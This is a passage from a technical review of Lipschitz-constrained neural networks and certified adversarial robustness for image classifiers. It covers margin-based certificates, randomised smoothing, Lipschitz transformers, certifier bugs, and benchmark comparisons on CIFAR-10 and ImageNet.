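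Both weight matrices now have spectral norm 1. They must also be close to orthogonal, because small singular values shorten some gradients even when the norm is 1. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) explains that an orthogonal matrix avoids this because its transpose, which multiplies the gradient during backpropagation, is also orthogonal and so preserves the gradient's length.

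Anil and colleagues measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, which equals the largest difference in average score a 1-Lipschitz function can create between two sets of inputs. They built pairs of distributions in 128 dimensions for which this difference is exactly 1. Three-layer networks reached 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with sorted pairs and 1.00 when they sorted the whole layer. In a similar test comparing CIFAR-10 pictures with generated ones, replacing spectral normalisation with nearly orthogonal weights raised the difference from 1.12 to 1.39 for ReLU and from 1.62 to 2.08 for sorted pairs.

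A network does best on these tests if its slope is 1 everywhere, which classification does not require. But ReLU networks also stayed below their Lipschitz limit on handwritten digits. With a limit of 10, the steepest slope Anil and colleagues observed was closer to 8. When they trained ReLU networks with smaller limits, the neurons were active more often. In the worst case, about 10 per cent were always active, so they added no nonlinearity.

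### Which functions these networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired. The proof requires that the networks can take any two values at any two points, provided that the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. It also requires that the networks can represent the maximum and minimum of any two functions they can represent, which sorting provides directly. However, the theorem assumes a limit on the row sums of absolute weights in the later layers, and they left open the case where spectral norms are limited instead.

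ReLU is sufficient in residual networks. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves the same approximation result for networks of CPL-type layers. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, such a layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. With two inputs and W = (−1, 1)/√2, it sorts them, so these layers can do everything that sorting pairs can. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which concerns networks that only alternate weight matrices with activations.

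Their first theorem limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole function but not the norm of the network's initial linear map. In practice, researchers usually limit that norm to 1, a case the theorem does not cover. A second theorem sets explicit limits for every layer and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, although the number of layers may be very large.

Both theorems concern functions with a single output, such as the score w·φ(x) of a two-class classifier, whereas a feature map has many outputs. Murari and colleagues show that a related family of networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but some networks in that family are not 1-Lipschitz. So for Euclidean distance, it remains unknown whether 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz feature map.

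### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

Let s(x) be the vector of class scores and L its Lipschitz constant, which is at most the spectral norm of the head times the constant of φ. Suppose that class y has the highest score and leads the next class by a margin M. The difference between two entries of a vector is at most √2 times the vector's length, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the vector (1, −1). A perturbation δ therefore changes the gap between y and any other class by at most

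√2 ‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖.

The gap was at least M, so y keeps the highest score as long as ‖δ‖ is less than M/(√2 L). For example, if L = 1 and the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and no perturbation shorter than 0.35 changes the label. The check takes one run of the network.

The √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. Bounding each gap separately often gives a larger radius. The gap between the scores for y and j is (w_y − w_j)·φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times that of φ. For example, suppose φ is 1-Lipschitz and there are two classes, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. Their difference also has length 1, so the guaranteed radius is M. The head has spectral norm √1.5, so the general formula gives M/√3.

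The guarantee says that the label is stable, not that it is correct, which is why certified robust accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

### Losses that enlarge margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, so training has to enlarge them. Certifying an image at radius ε requires a margin greater than √2 Lε. The hinge loss is the amount by which the margin falls short of this threshold, or zero if the margin exceeds it. With L = 1 and ε = 0.25, the threshold is 0.354, so an image with a margin of 0.2 has a loss of 0.154.

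A smoother alternative is a modified cross-entropy loss that subtracts an offset, typically √2 Lε, from the score of the correct class, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting loss by t. A higher temperature gives more weight to images that already have the required margin. With two classes, a margin of 0.5 and an offset of 0.354, a small increase in the margin lowers the loss by 0.46 times that increase if t = 1, but only 0.05 times if t = 0.05. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

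GloRo, a method by Klas Leino and colleagues, adds an extra class that means "not certified". This class's score is the highest score among the losing classes plus √2 Lε, so it ranks first whenever the margin is too small to certify the prediction. Training with ordinary cross-entropy then teaches the network to avoid the extra class. Two later losses use the limited slope more selectively. EMMA requires a large margin only over the classes that are close competitors for a given image, and BRONet's loss gives less reward for widening margins that are already large.

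### Rescaling scores and the decision boundary

A classifier with a limited Lipschitz constant can still draw complicated boundaries between classes. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, cite a simple argument for this from Louis Béthune and colleagues' *Pay attention to your loss* (2021). Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives a classifier with constant 1. The order of the scores does not change, so every input keeps its label and the decision boundary does not move.

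As in the earlier ten-layer example, rescaling leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged. But any Lipschitz classifier can be rescaled to meet the limit without changing its decision boundary, so the limit does not exclude any of these boundaries. The temperature in the loss similarly rescales the scores. Dividing 1-Lipschitz scores by t = 0.05 makes them equivalent to the scores of a 20-Lipschitz network in the loss, so small scores need not prevent training from fitting the data.

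A boundary between two images with different labels limits their guaranteed radii, which cannot add up to more than the distance c between the images. Huster and colleagues found that for 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away, so a classifier could in principle guarantee a radius of 2.29 for them. They constructed such a function, whose score is 1 at each image of one class and −1 at each image of the other, and moves steadily to 0 at a distance of c/2 from the image. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/c.

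This function only memorises the images and would probably classify new ones badly, so 2.29 is not a realistic target. Huster and colleagues use it to show that their objection is to how networks bound their constant, not to Lipschitz limits themselves. Sorting activations and CPL-type layers remove much of that objection for scalar scores, but the approximation theorems do not cover how large a network must be or whether training will find the right function.

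### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing instead starts with any classifier, however steep, and averages its predictions over Gaussian noise added to the input. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy of x a cat, when the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel. Let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Brau and colleagues restate a result by Hadi Salman and colleagues that Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) always has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

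A classifier with a flat boundary attains this limit. If x is a distance r inside the cat region, a noisy copy stays inside with probability p = Ψ(r/σ). Then Ψ⁻¹(p) = r/σ, which changes by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance, the fastest rate the result allows for any classifier.

The smoothed classifier chooses the most probable label. If the top two labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, its answer cannot change within a radius of

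(σ/2) (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. In practice, one estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half.

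*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also gets a Lipschitz feature map, by averaging the features φ(x + z) over Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ. If every feature vector has length 1, the averaged map has Lipschitz constant at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. This is because the derivative of the average in a unit direction u equals the mean of φ(x + z)(u·z)/σ². Since φ has length 1, the length of this derivative is at most the mean of |u·z|/σ², which is √(2/π)/σ.

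The variance bound then applies to a linear predictor on the smoothed features, with no assumption about the original network. It doesn't apply to the original predictor, because smoothing only limits how much the average over noisy copies changes when the photograph changes. The scores of individual copies may still vary a great deal.

### Lipschitz transformers

Most work on 1-Lipschitz networks leaves out transformers because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, excludes them for this reason. LipsFormer, an early attempt at a Lipschitz transformer, replaced each non-Lipschitz component with a Lipschitz substitute but did not limit the weights during training.

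Newhouse and colleagues limit the weights throughout. They also make three changes to the architecture:

- Each of the N residual connections becomes a weighted average, with weight (N − 1)/N on the input and 1/N on the block's output.
- Attention divides its dot products by the number of dimensions d instead of √d, which gives it a constant of 1 as long as its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1.
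- They remove layer normalisation, which rescales each token and can stretch small differences.

One method limits the weights with either spectral normalisation or a polynomial that lowers large singular values and barely changes small ones. It uses Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the polynomial strength needed to keep each matrix within its limit can be calculated.

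A small model with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's works, predicted 60 per cent of the next tokens correctly with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. The results were much weaker for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
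|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues, weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also trained on four times as much text as the others. Once weight norms exceed 1, the tokens can grow from block to block. The bound for attention grows with the size of the tokens, and the bounds for successive blocks multiply. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to usefully limit how much predictions can change.

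The true constant may be far smaller than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this to mean that the model operates far from the worst case. The weight limits also kept training stable for the modified architecture, which diverged without them. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows some of the transformer's design and avoids the problem by replacing attention with shifts.

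### Errors in certifiers

A certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but a program has to compute it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make GloRo's published code certify labels that are not robust.

The first was a bug in the calculation of the spectral norms. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This leaves the function essentially unchanged, but the program eventually computed a tiny Lipschitz constant. It certified 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to perturbations of length 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could exploit this bug to publish a model that falsely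 appears robust.

The second bug was that the program certified the label at any radius when all the scores were equal, even though the smallest change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Third, rounding made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for models with very small weights.

Even without these errors, GloRo uses power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below, so the guaranteed radius can be too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values, so the largest one increasingly dominates the Frobenius norm. After n rounds, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the miniature's matrix A, whose true norm is 4, the bounds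 after zero to three rounds are 5, 4.28, 4.05 and 4.002.

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check a proof that a program meets its specification, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. At a radius of 0.3, the stricter method certified 95.74 per cent of the test digits for a network trained with GloRo, only slightly less than the 95.76 per cent certified by the original code. But it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it took hours to compute tight bounds for a CIFAR-10 model.

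No comparable proof covers the largest 1-Lipschitz networks. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on rounding throughout the calculation, not only in the final margin check.

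## Measured robustness to worst-case perturbations

A 1-Lipschitz network provides a radius around each image within which the predicted label cannot change. Researchers usually test small images at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The smallest radius, about 0.14, lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values, so the same radius lets an attacker change each one by 0.09 steps. Radius 1, a common choice in work on randomised smoothing, allows 0.66 steps per value on ImageNet, about the same as 36/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

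### Certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10, including LiResNet, a residual network trained with a penalty on its estimated Lipschitz constant, and BRONet, which uses orthogonal convolutions computed in frequency space. The table gives percentage accuracy for networks trained without generated images.

| Network | Parameters | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
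|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CPL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026), smaller | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
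| LipNeXt (2026), larger | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by about 12 points in five years, but the ranking of methods depends on the radius. AOL has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, so someone who cares about larger perturbations might still prefer it to LipNeXt.

The larger LipNeXt also certifies more images at 36/255 than the best earlier networks on two harder datasets. It certifies 44.1 per cent of images on CIFAR-100, up from 40.2 per cent, and 35.0 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, up from 29.0 per cent. Trained with generated images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters correctly classifies 92.7 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and certifies 81.7 per cent at 36/255, 68.6 per cent at 72/255 and 55.8 per cent at 108/255. These certified figures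 appear to be the highest for 1-Lipschitz networks at these radii as of late 2026.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each of the two radii, each with two billion parameters. The network for 36/255 classifies 57.0 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly and certifies 41.2 per cent. The network for radius 1 classifies 41.0 per cent correctly and certifies 22.4 per cent. At 36/255, BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certifies 37.6 per cent without generated images and 40.7 per cent with them. LipNeXt, which did not use generated images on ImageNet, leads by 3.6 points in the first case and only 0.5 in the second. At radius 1, the only earlier network in the comparison is a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, which certifies 14.2 per cent. LipNeXt's lead of eight points therefore reflects a much larger network as well as a different design.

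### Architecture, size and data

The choice of layer now makes little difference by itself. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier ways of limiting the layers' norms, all in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranges only from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent. The Cayley network certifies 77.7 per cent, about 16 points more than the 2021 version, although both use the same formula for orthogonal matrices, so most of the gain must come from the size of the network, the training method and the data.

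Other parts of the architecture can have a large effect on certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts that let LipNeXt combine information from neighbouring positions, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent. Shifting all the features instead of a quarter of them gave 67.4 per cent, possibly because the network then lost information about where things were in the picture. Changes to the activation function, the positional information or the steps that keep the matrices orthogonal each lowered accuracy by only about a point. All the LipNeXt networks used the EMMA loss, so these tests do not isolate its effect.

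More parameters improve certified accuracy only if there is enough data. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Even larger networks overfitted, becoming more accurate on unaltered images while their certified accuracy fell. On ImageNet, which has far more photographs, certified accuracy kept rising with network size. On a 400-class subset, making a 32-layer network four times as wide (about 16 times as large) raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Adding layers helped less, with no further gain beyond 64.

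Generated images had a larger effect, especially at large radii. For the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters, they added 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) tested two older designs with 1, 5 or 10 million such images and found that larger networks could benefit more from the generated images.

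In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) varied the amount of original training data. On CIFAR-10, each doubling added about 5 points of certified accuracy, so a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images if the trend continued. Brau and colleagues doubt that more data can keep providing such gains indefinitely.

### Why robust learning can need more data

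Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but no learning method can find the robust one without an enormous training set. For 50,000 training examples, it works as follows:

1. Each input has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random.
2. A fixed table assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every combination of these 22 features. The entries of the table are random.
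3. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

A classifier that reads the sign of the last feature is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with a change of size δ. A robust classifier needs the table, which has about 4.2 million entries. The training set contains at most 1.2 per cent of them, and any method can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51 per cent on average. A classifier built from the whole table could reach 100 per cent.

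Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this pattern in real images, which are less extreme because similar pictures usually have the same label. When they projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the variation between pictures, networks could still classify the projections well. Ordinary classifiers can use these faint signals, but robust ones cannot, because a small perturbation can overwrite these signals. In the same study, 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly, so their poor results on new images are not due to an inability to represent a suitable function.

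Earlier theory had suggested the same. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues for two overlapping Gaussian clusters. Training an ordinary classifier takes a constant number of examples, while training a robust one takes a number that grows with the dimension of the data.

### Comparison with smoothing and adversarial training

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified robustness in Euclidean distance. On ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the standard method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues improved it by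 using a pretrained image generator to remove most of the noise from each noisy copy of the image before classifying it.

Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, so its results are empirical. Two of the best results come from Zekai Wang and colleagues' *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and a 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, which Brau and colleagues cite as the state of the art. Both studies used generated images.

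| Method | Images | Largest perturbation | Accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | Length 36/255 | 41.2% | Proof |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | Length 1 | 22.4% | Proof |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | Length 1 | 37% | Proof with high confidence |
| Smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | ImageNet | Length 0.5 | 71% | Proof with high confidence |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | Length 108/255 | 55.8% | Proof |
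| Adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Length 128/255 | 85% | Attacks |
| Adversarial training (Bartoldson and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 74% | Attacks |

A guarantee at length 0.5 includes every perturbation of length 36/255, so Carlini and colleagues' 71 per cent can be compared directly with LipNeXt's 41.2 per cent. Part of the difference comes from Carlini and colleagues' pretrained models, which had learned from more images. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing can wrongly certify an image, usually with a probability below 0.1 per cent. It also takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a 71 per cent result is about 1.4 points, far too small to explain the gap with LipNeXt.

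The comparison with adversarial training is less certain, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The 29-point gap between LipNeXt at 108/255 and Wang and colleagues' network therefore combines any real difference in robustness with the uncertainty in both measurements.

Bartoldson and colleagues' result uses a different limit, a change of at most 8/255 in each colour value. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount produces a perturbation of length 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. But an attacker limited to length 36/255 can change a single value by 36/255, which exceeds the 8/255 limit. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so the 74 per cent is not comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7 per cent.

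A third way to measure a perturbation is to add up the absolute changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3 by this measure. An equal change to all 3,072 values in an image reaches that radius at a Euclidean length of only 3/√3072, or about 0.054, so the result does not cover most perturbations of Euclidean length 36/255, or about 0.141.

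Adversarial training also has limits. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to Brau and colleagues, the trend in that study shows robustness levelling off at about 90 per cent, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

### Spectral normalisation with adversarial training

Lipschitz limits can also help adversarial training without providing a useful certificate. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) observed that adversarial training overfits badly. An adversarially trained version of AlexNet classified 99 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 50 per cent of attacked test images. Limiting the spectral norm of each layer lowered accuracy on the attacked training images to 92 per cent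 and raised it on the attacked test images to 62 per cent.

These attacks took 15 gradient steps and had a length of about 2.44, which is 5 per cent of the average image's length. This number is not comparable with the radii above, because the pixels were probably rescaled. It implies an average image length of 49, which is implausible on a scale from 0 to 1, where a completely white image has length 55.

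Farnia and colleagues tested 42 combinations of data, network and training method. Under the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation raised a ResNet's accuracy from 49 to 55 per cent and an Inception network's from 53 to 58 per cent. It often made little difference on MNIST, where accuracy under attack was usually already high. Adversarial training alone protected AlexNet better than spectral normalisation alone, and combining the two worked best.

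Parseval networks, by contrast, gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10 from combining the two. Farnia and colleagues may have seen a larger gain because they used no other regularisation in their main experiments, which left more overfitting to correct. When they added a single regulariser to the adversarially trained AlexNet, validation accuracy rose from 48 per cent to 52 with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), 54 with batch normalisation, 55 with weight decay and 60 with spectral normalisation.

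Their experiments also show that measuring a convolution's norm incorrectly can reduce robustness. With a limit of 1.6 per layer, normalising the reshaped kernel, as Miyato and colleagues did, left the two convolutions with true norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Validation accuracy under attack was 55 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the limit applied to the convolutions themselves.

### Whether large layer norms cause vulnerability

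Making a network easier to compress can raise its spectral norms even if its Frobenius norms stay the same, because the layers then stretch a few directions much more than the rest.

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers can exploit the directions a layer stretches most. They trained a small network on MNIST with a penalty that concentrates the singular values, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy under attack fell sharply, the attacks increasingly pointed along those directions, and the features moved further relative to their original length.

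Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in larger convolutional networks and transformers when they made a few neurons or filters dominate each layer. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect. In one experiment, they trained a feature map φ on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained only a new linear predictor for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the feature map was, the less robust the new classifier was, so a weakness in φ can carry over to a task φ was not trained for.

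Youwei Liang and Dong Huang, however, found in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that several penalties on layer norms, including weight decay, improved ordinary accuracy but slightly reduced robustness. Networks from three kinds of adversarial training had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. Liang and Huang also proved that a robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

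These findings are compatible with the theory of certificates. A small constant together with a large margin guarantees robustness, but a network can be robust without a small constant or small layer norms. For example, its margins may be large enough to compensate, its layers may partly cancel each other, or its steep regions may lie far from any real image. Barsbey and colleagues avoided the effect of overall scale by fixing the Frobenius norm, and Farnia and colleagues chose each limit by its performance on validation images. Lowering layer norms without regard to margins, as a general penalty may do, is a less reliable way to improve robustness.

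### The cost in accuracy on unaltered images

Lipschitz limits often reduce ordinary accuracy, but the size of the loss varies. The wide residual network in Cisse and colleagues' experiments correctly classified 95.6 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 92.7 per cent for the best LipNeXt. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, at 79.7 against 63.6 per cent. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz penalty raised accuracy by 0.12 points on MNIST and lowered it by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training has a similar effect. The same paper cites accuracy figures for TRADES, a method that balances accuracy and robustness, of 84.9 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 56.6 per cent under attack.

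The Lipschitz limit used in training determines where a network falls between accuracy and robustness. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network with a limit of 32 was much more accurate than one with a limit of 1. Rescaling the second network's scores after training would not improve its accuracy, because rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels. The limit has to be higher during training, when it affects which function the network learns.

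Chiron and colleagues propose choosing the limit so that the network is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. After each pass through the training data, they find the number T that gives the best probabilities on separate images when the scores are divided by it, and replace the limit L with L/T. If L is 40 and the network is overconfident with T = 1.25, the next limit is 32. Four starting values led to the same final limit. This is a reasonable default, but someone who needs larger certified radii may still want a lower limit.

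For some problems, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes distributions in which many weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, but a robust classifier has to ignore them. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and each of 10,000 features equals 0.05 times the label plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. The average of the features has the wrong sign in only about 3 cases in ten million, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can reverse it. If the only other feature is too large for the attacker to reverse but matches the label just 90 per cent of the time, a robust classifier has to rely on it and is ten points less accurate than one that uses the average.

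Overlapping classes also limit robustness, because two nearby images with different labels cannot both have large radii. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit on certified accuracy from this overlap. On all four datasets tested, the limit fell as the radius grew, and it fell faster on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST.

At the usual radii, however, overlap seems unlikely to explain most of the loss on standard images. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that images from different classes in several standard datasets are more than twice the usual perturbation size apart. They proved that this separation allows a classifier with a suitable local Lipschitz constant to be both accurate and robust. Huster and colleagues' distances for CIFAR-10 agree with this, since half of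 their 4.58 is about 16 times the radius of 36/255. These measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so they do not rule out closer pairs elsewhere. Prach and Lampert point to human vision as further evidence, since people classify most such images accurately and small perturbations rarely mislead them.

A suitable classifier may therefore exist but be hard to learn from the available images, and it may also need a very large network. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of networks that fit noisy training labels more closely than the noise level. For n training examples of d values each and a network with p parameters, the constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p), provided the inputs have a concentration property like that of Gaussian data. Fitting the labels smoothly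 therefore takes roughly nd parameters, while about n are enough to fit them without that requirement.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, which is more than the number of parameters in LiResNet or BRONet but less than the number in the larger LipNeXt. For ImageNet, it is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt. These figures are rough, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. They are consistent with the continuing gains from larger networks on ImageNet. 1-Lipschitz networks can already fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so adding parameters without more data is unlikely to help much there.

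## Measured robustness to random noise, corruptions and augmentations

A certificate covers every perturbation up to a small size, but cameras and weather produce particular kinds of change that are much larger. The standard tests for these are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, its counterpart for small images. Both apply 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, they found that years of progress in network design had barely changed how well networks withstood corruption relative to their accuracy on clean images.

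The most useful experiment would compare a 1-Lipschitz network with an unconstrained one on each corruption. The evidence is indirect because the closest studies instead test looser constraints, classifiers smoothed with noise, or training methods with a similar effect.

### Gaussian noise

In theory, a penalty on the Jacobian should make predictions vary less under small independent noise. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports that such a penalty made networks significantly more robust to both random noise and attacks. Johansson and colleagues saw no clear benefit under noise. This is perhaps because they tuned their penalties only on clean images, whereas the penalty strength in the 2019 paper was chosen partly by accuracy under noise.

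*Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) tested ResNet-20, a small residual network, with a training method motivated by Lipschitz continuity. With a weak training distortion, the network matched an ordinary one on clean CIFAR-10 images and outperformed it as the test distortion grew. But exposure to distortion during training may explain part of this gain.

A Lipschitz constraint on the head alone seems to do little for accuracy. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) compared Bayesian classifiers on top of a vision transformer, with and without Lipschitz regularisation. Under unstructured noise, accuracy fell by about 27 per cent, with negligible differences between the classifiers. This is unsurprising, because the constraint can shrink all the scores without changing which is highest. However, the regularised classifier's uncertainty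 estimates varied much less between training runs and datasets.

Noise robustness also depends on choices other than the usual penalties, such as input normalization and pooling. Image networks typically divide each colour channel by a standard deviation before the first layer, and *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) notes that a smaller divisor gives a larger Lipschitz bound. Dividing by 0.25, for example, multiplies the bound by 4, although training can offset this with smaller weights. The paper also restates a classical result about pooling, which merges neighbouring features into one. Suppose four features have the same true value and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Their average is unbiased and has a standard deviation of σ/2, but their maximum is too high by about 1.03σ on average, and a variance bound does not cover this bias.

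### Corruptions by type

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a method that uses spectral normalisation to help networks recognise unfamiliar inputs. The method allowed layer norms of up to 6 in a wide residual network. If each residual block adds one such layer to its input, ten blocks could stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. In the extended study, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a network with a spectrally normalised feature map classified 76.4 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly but only 40.6 per cent of corrupted ones. A loose limit therefore leaves a network vulnerable to corruptions, but this result provides little evidence about tight limits.

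Randomised smoothing gives a tighter limit, because the transformed class probabilities of a smoothed classifier have a known Lipschitz constant. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10-C and grouped the corruptions by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness alternates across a picture. Spatial frequency ranges from uniform brightness, the lowest, to one-pixel stripes, the highest.

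- The high-frequency group contained three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- The middle group contained four kinds of blur and elastic distortion.
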